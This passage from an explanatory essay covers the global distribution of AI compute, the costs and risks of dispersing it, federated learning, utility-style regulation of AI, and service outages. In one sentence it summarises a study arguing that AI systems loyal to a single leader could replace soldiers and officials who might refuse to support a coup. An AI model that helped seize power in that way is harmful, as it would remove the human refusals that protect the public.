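| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | V100 (2017), better suited to inference |
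| Compute Desert | All others, including Norway and Kenya | No GPUs from these companies |

The United States and China together had 49 of the GPU regions, and the other 28 countries had 52. China had more than the United States (27 to 22), but its regions mostly offered older chips. Only American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues focused mainly on legal power, since a government can enforce its rules most easily on equipment in its own territory. A Compute North country could demand an audit before anyone trained a model there. A Compute South country could influence which models run locally but would have less say over how developers make them. People in the Compute Desert depend on cloud services that run entirely under other countries' laws.

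The map shows where chips are available but not how many, so a region with a hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. Experts the team interviewed thought American regions had more of any given chip, so a count of chips would probably show a wider gap.

By mid-2025 Oxford researchers had extended the survey to nine companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training. The two surveys can't show a trend, because they cover different companies and may count different chips. In South America, for example, the second survey found AI chips only in Brazil, although the first had found them in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The OECD has since automated a more detailed version of the count, but it still doesn't show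 how many chips there are.

If independence also requires domestic cloud companies, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. Ownership matters because a cloud company also answers to its home government. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, police can demand data from an American company even if it stores the data abroad.

In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's co-location capacity, meaning data-centre space that companies rent for their own equipment, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent (World Bank, 2025). These figures include ordinary servers, so they are only a rough guide to how AI compute is distributed.

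### Would local hardware narrow the gap?

Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries and found that cheap electricity would do little to help poor countries catch up. Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost of computing and sells at a global price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any other country in the comparison, yet it has 5 megawatts of capacity.

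The cost of borrowing matters more than the cost of electricity. An operator that pays 10 percentage points more for its capital spends an extra 29 cents per GPU-hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. Small hardware doesn't avoid this problem, because a $2,000 gaming card costs more than the average annual income in any low-income country.

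Spreading chips out also doesn't change where they are made, and a country that makes chips may not host many. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips but was in the Compute South in 2023. Developing countries supply about half of the world's AI hardware exports, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın güç deposu veri merkezleri*, but having a factory doesn't give Malaysia or Mexico control over who may buy the finished servers. The American government can block a sale of Nvidia chips whether the buyer wants to put them in one building or in ten thousand homes. Brookings (2026) therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries buy from several suppliers and insist on systems that work together.

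Local data centres can still help where there is very little compute. The company Cassava is installing 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five African countries. Computer Weekly's opinion article *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* cites an Nvidia estimate that Africa previously had about 80. That estimate probably leaves out gaming cards and some cloud companies' chips. If each new GPU matched an H100, the 12,000 would be 0.06 per cent of the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

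Sharing could let such hardware serve more people. India has promised 38,000 subsidised GPUs, but Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, point out that a GPU in Hyderabad does little for a researcher in Accra without rules for access and scheduling. They use as their example the computing grid for the CERN particle-physics laboratory, which links 170 centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. Everyone involved can locate the grid's hardware, and many countries help to run it.

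The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful about "small AI", meaning cheap tools that can work where computing power and internet access are limited. Some of these tools run on the user's device. Others answer by text message or voice call on a basic phone, so the model has to run on someone else's server. These tools can give farmers better weather forecasts without giving their country more control over AI. They also have many people still to reach. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) says that 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use.

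### Protection from the powerful, or weapons for attackers?

Many supporters of dispersal fear what a few companies or governments could do with AI that nobody else has. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful institutions invest in people partly because they need their work, and might stop if AI could do it instead. Tom Davidson and colleagues describe a more direct danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems loyal to one leader could do their jobs and might never do so.

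Spreading out the hardware only helps with this if control spreads too. SPAN's nodes would give their hosts no power over anyone. Someone who owns a gaming card controls it, but it would take about 7 million such cards to match Colossus 2. The owner can use the card to keep conversations away from a company or a government, but not to compete with either.

The opposing argument is that wider access arms more attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Most people would never have built one, but a few would have been enough to destroy cities. The danger can be written as:

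- Successful attacks per year = number of people with the capability × chance that each one attacks × share of attacks that get past the defences

Suppose 100 organisations have a dangerous capability and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. On average, there will be one attempted attack per century. If a million people have the capability and each is just as unlikely to use it, there will be about 100 attempts a year. Defences that stop 99 per cent of them would still let through about one a year, and defences would have to stop 99.99 per cent to reduce that to one per century.

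Supporters of dispersal must therefore assume either that defence keeps pace as a capability spreads or that concentrated power would do more harm than the extra attacks. Opponents assume that attackers will keep an advantage in at least one field where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. The formula also leaves out the size of each attack, which matters because a government with millions of chips could do far more damage than a person with one.

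The evidence on defence is better for software than for biology. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that more investment in finding software flaws could help attackers at first, because they need only one flaw, but help defenders later, once they search hard enough to find and fix nearly all of them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

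But many organisations are slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Biological defences are slower still. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. So the case for spreading a capability seems much stronger for a model that is good at finding software flaws than for one that can help design a pathogen.

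### What scattered networks have that large firms lack

Better methods for training across scattered hardware won't do much to weaken the largest companies, which can use them too, as Kryś and colleagues point out. DiLoCo, one such method, came from Google DeepMind. Large companies can also afford better hardware. Fast memory alone can make up almost half the cost of the most advanced chips.

Kryś and colleagues think private data could be the networks' real advantage. Car owners and hospitals may not want to hand their records to an AI company, but they might train a shared model on their own machines and send out only the model updates. Sarthak Pati and colleagues (2022) trained a model this way to outline brain tumours, using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33 per cent better at outlining the part a surgeon could remove than a model trained on public data.

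That model was far smaller than a leading language model, and the participants were known institutions rather than strangers. The updates can also reveal some of the data unless the participants add further protection. Google has used a similar method on Android keyboards since 2017, so the technique gives networks no lasting advantage, and they would have to win by being more trusted than Google.

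Their other advantage is that people have already paid for the hardware. Five RTX 5090 gaming cards, which roughly equal one H100, use about 50 cents of electricity an hour at American household prices. Renting an H100 for an hour might cost $2. The network is therefore cheaper as long as scattered training needs less than four times as much compute as training in one place. Epoch AI estimated that it needs 1.5 times as much with eight copies of a model and 6 times as much with 10,000, so the saving could disappear in a very large network even if the owners charged only for their electricity.

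### Should AI be a public utility?

If most people come to depend on a few AI companies, governments could regulate them as public utilities. English and American courts have long required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveller who could pay. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois limit what Chicago grain warehouses charged, since farmers could hardly avoid using them. Railways, electricity companies and telephone companies later came under similar rules.

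A utility normally has to serve everyone in its area and needs permission before it stops. It can't treat similar customers differently, though it may charge a factory less than a house if the factory costs less to serve. A regulator also approves its prices, usually with a calculation like this:

- Allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (value of equipment × permitted rate of return)

This formula would be difficult to apply to AI. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If that equipment lasts five years, the buildings last twenty and the permitted return is 9 per cent, the company could collect about $10 billion in the first year, including $1 billion for electricity. If the regulator decided that the equipment would last ten years, the figure would fall by a quarter. Power lines last for decades,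 so electricity regulators rarely have to make a guess with such a large effect. A company also earns more under the formula by owning more equipment, which could encourage it to buy chips it doesn't need.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make a broader proposal that doesn't depend on setting prices in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They see too little competition in chips and cloud computing, and suggest rules to stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI businesses over other customers. They also favour a public option, meaning computing provided by the government. California has taken a small step in that direction with SB 53, which also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

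The main economic objection is that AI is not a natural monopoly. A second set of power lines on every street would be wasteful, but several AI companies already compete for the same users, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. This objection is more convincing for AI models than for the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The EU's lighter remedy for the cloud is its Data Act, which requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and bans switching charges from January 2027.

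A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety, since an AI company may have good reason to refuse a customer who asks for help with a weapon. Utility law could allow such refusals, just as carriers may turn away dangerous cargo, but a regulator would have to check that companies weren't using safety as an excuse to refuse competitors. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the Federal Communications Commission couldn't impose utility-style rules on internet providers under existing law, so similar rules for AI would probably need a new act of Congress.

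All the traditional duties assume an identifiable provider. A regulator could require SPAN to offer its nodes to every cloud customer on equal terms, even with the chips spread across 80,000 houses. But a person who runs a downloaded model has no supplier who could owe them service. In a peer-to-peer network with no organiser, there would be nobody a regulator could order to accept a customer or justify a price.

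### When the service stops

Cloud contracts usually leave most of the loss from an outage with the customer. In the Amazon failure of October 2025, the database errors lasted just under three hours. Under Amazon's standard terms, a customer gets a credit of about 10 per cent of the month's bill for the service after a failure of that length. A shop that pays $2,000 a month would get about $200 off, even if it lost $20,000 in sales. The shop's own customers would normally get nothing from Amazon.

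A provider can also withdraw a service on purpose. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the model, and after they complained, OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Customers who have no direct contract with the provider may not know which model they rely on until it changes.

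A local model removes some of these risks, because it doesn't need an internet connection and nobody can withdraw the user's copy. But the owner has to handle repairs and security updates, and may have no one to seek compensation from when something breaks.

The safest arrangement may be to use both a cloud service and a local model. If the cloud service is down 0.5 per cent of the time, its users lose about 44 hours a year. Suppose the local model is down 2 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would then be down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. The calculation fails if one power cut can stop both, and the local model, which is smaller, may not be good enough for the hardest tasks.

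Neither option helps people who have lost the ability to work without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, patients would bear part of the loss whenever the system was unavailable, whether it ran in a distant data centre or on a nearby computer.
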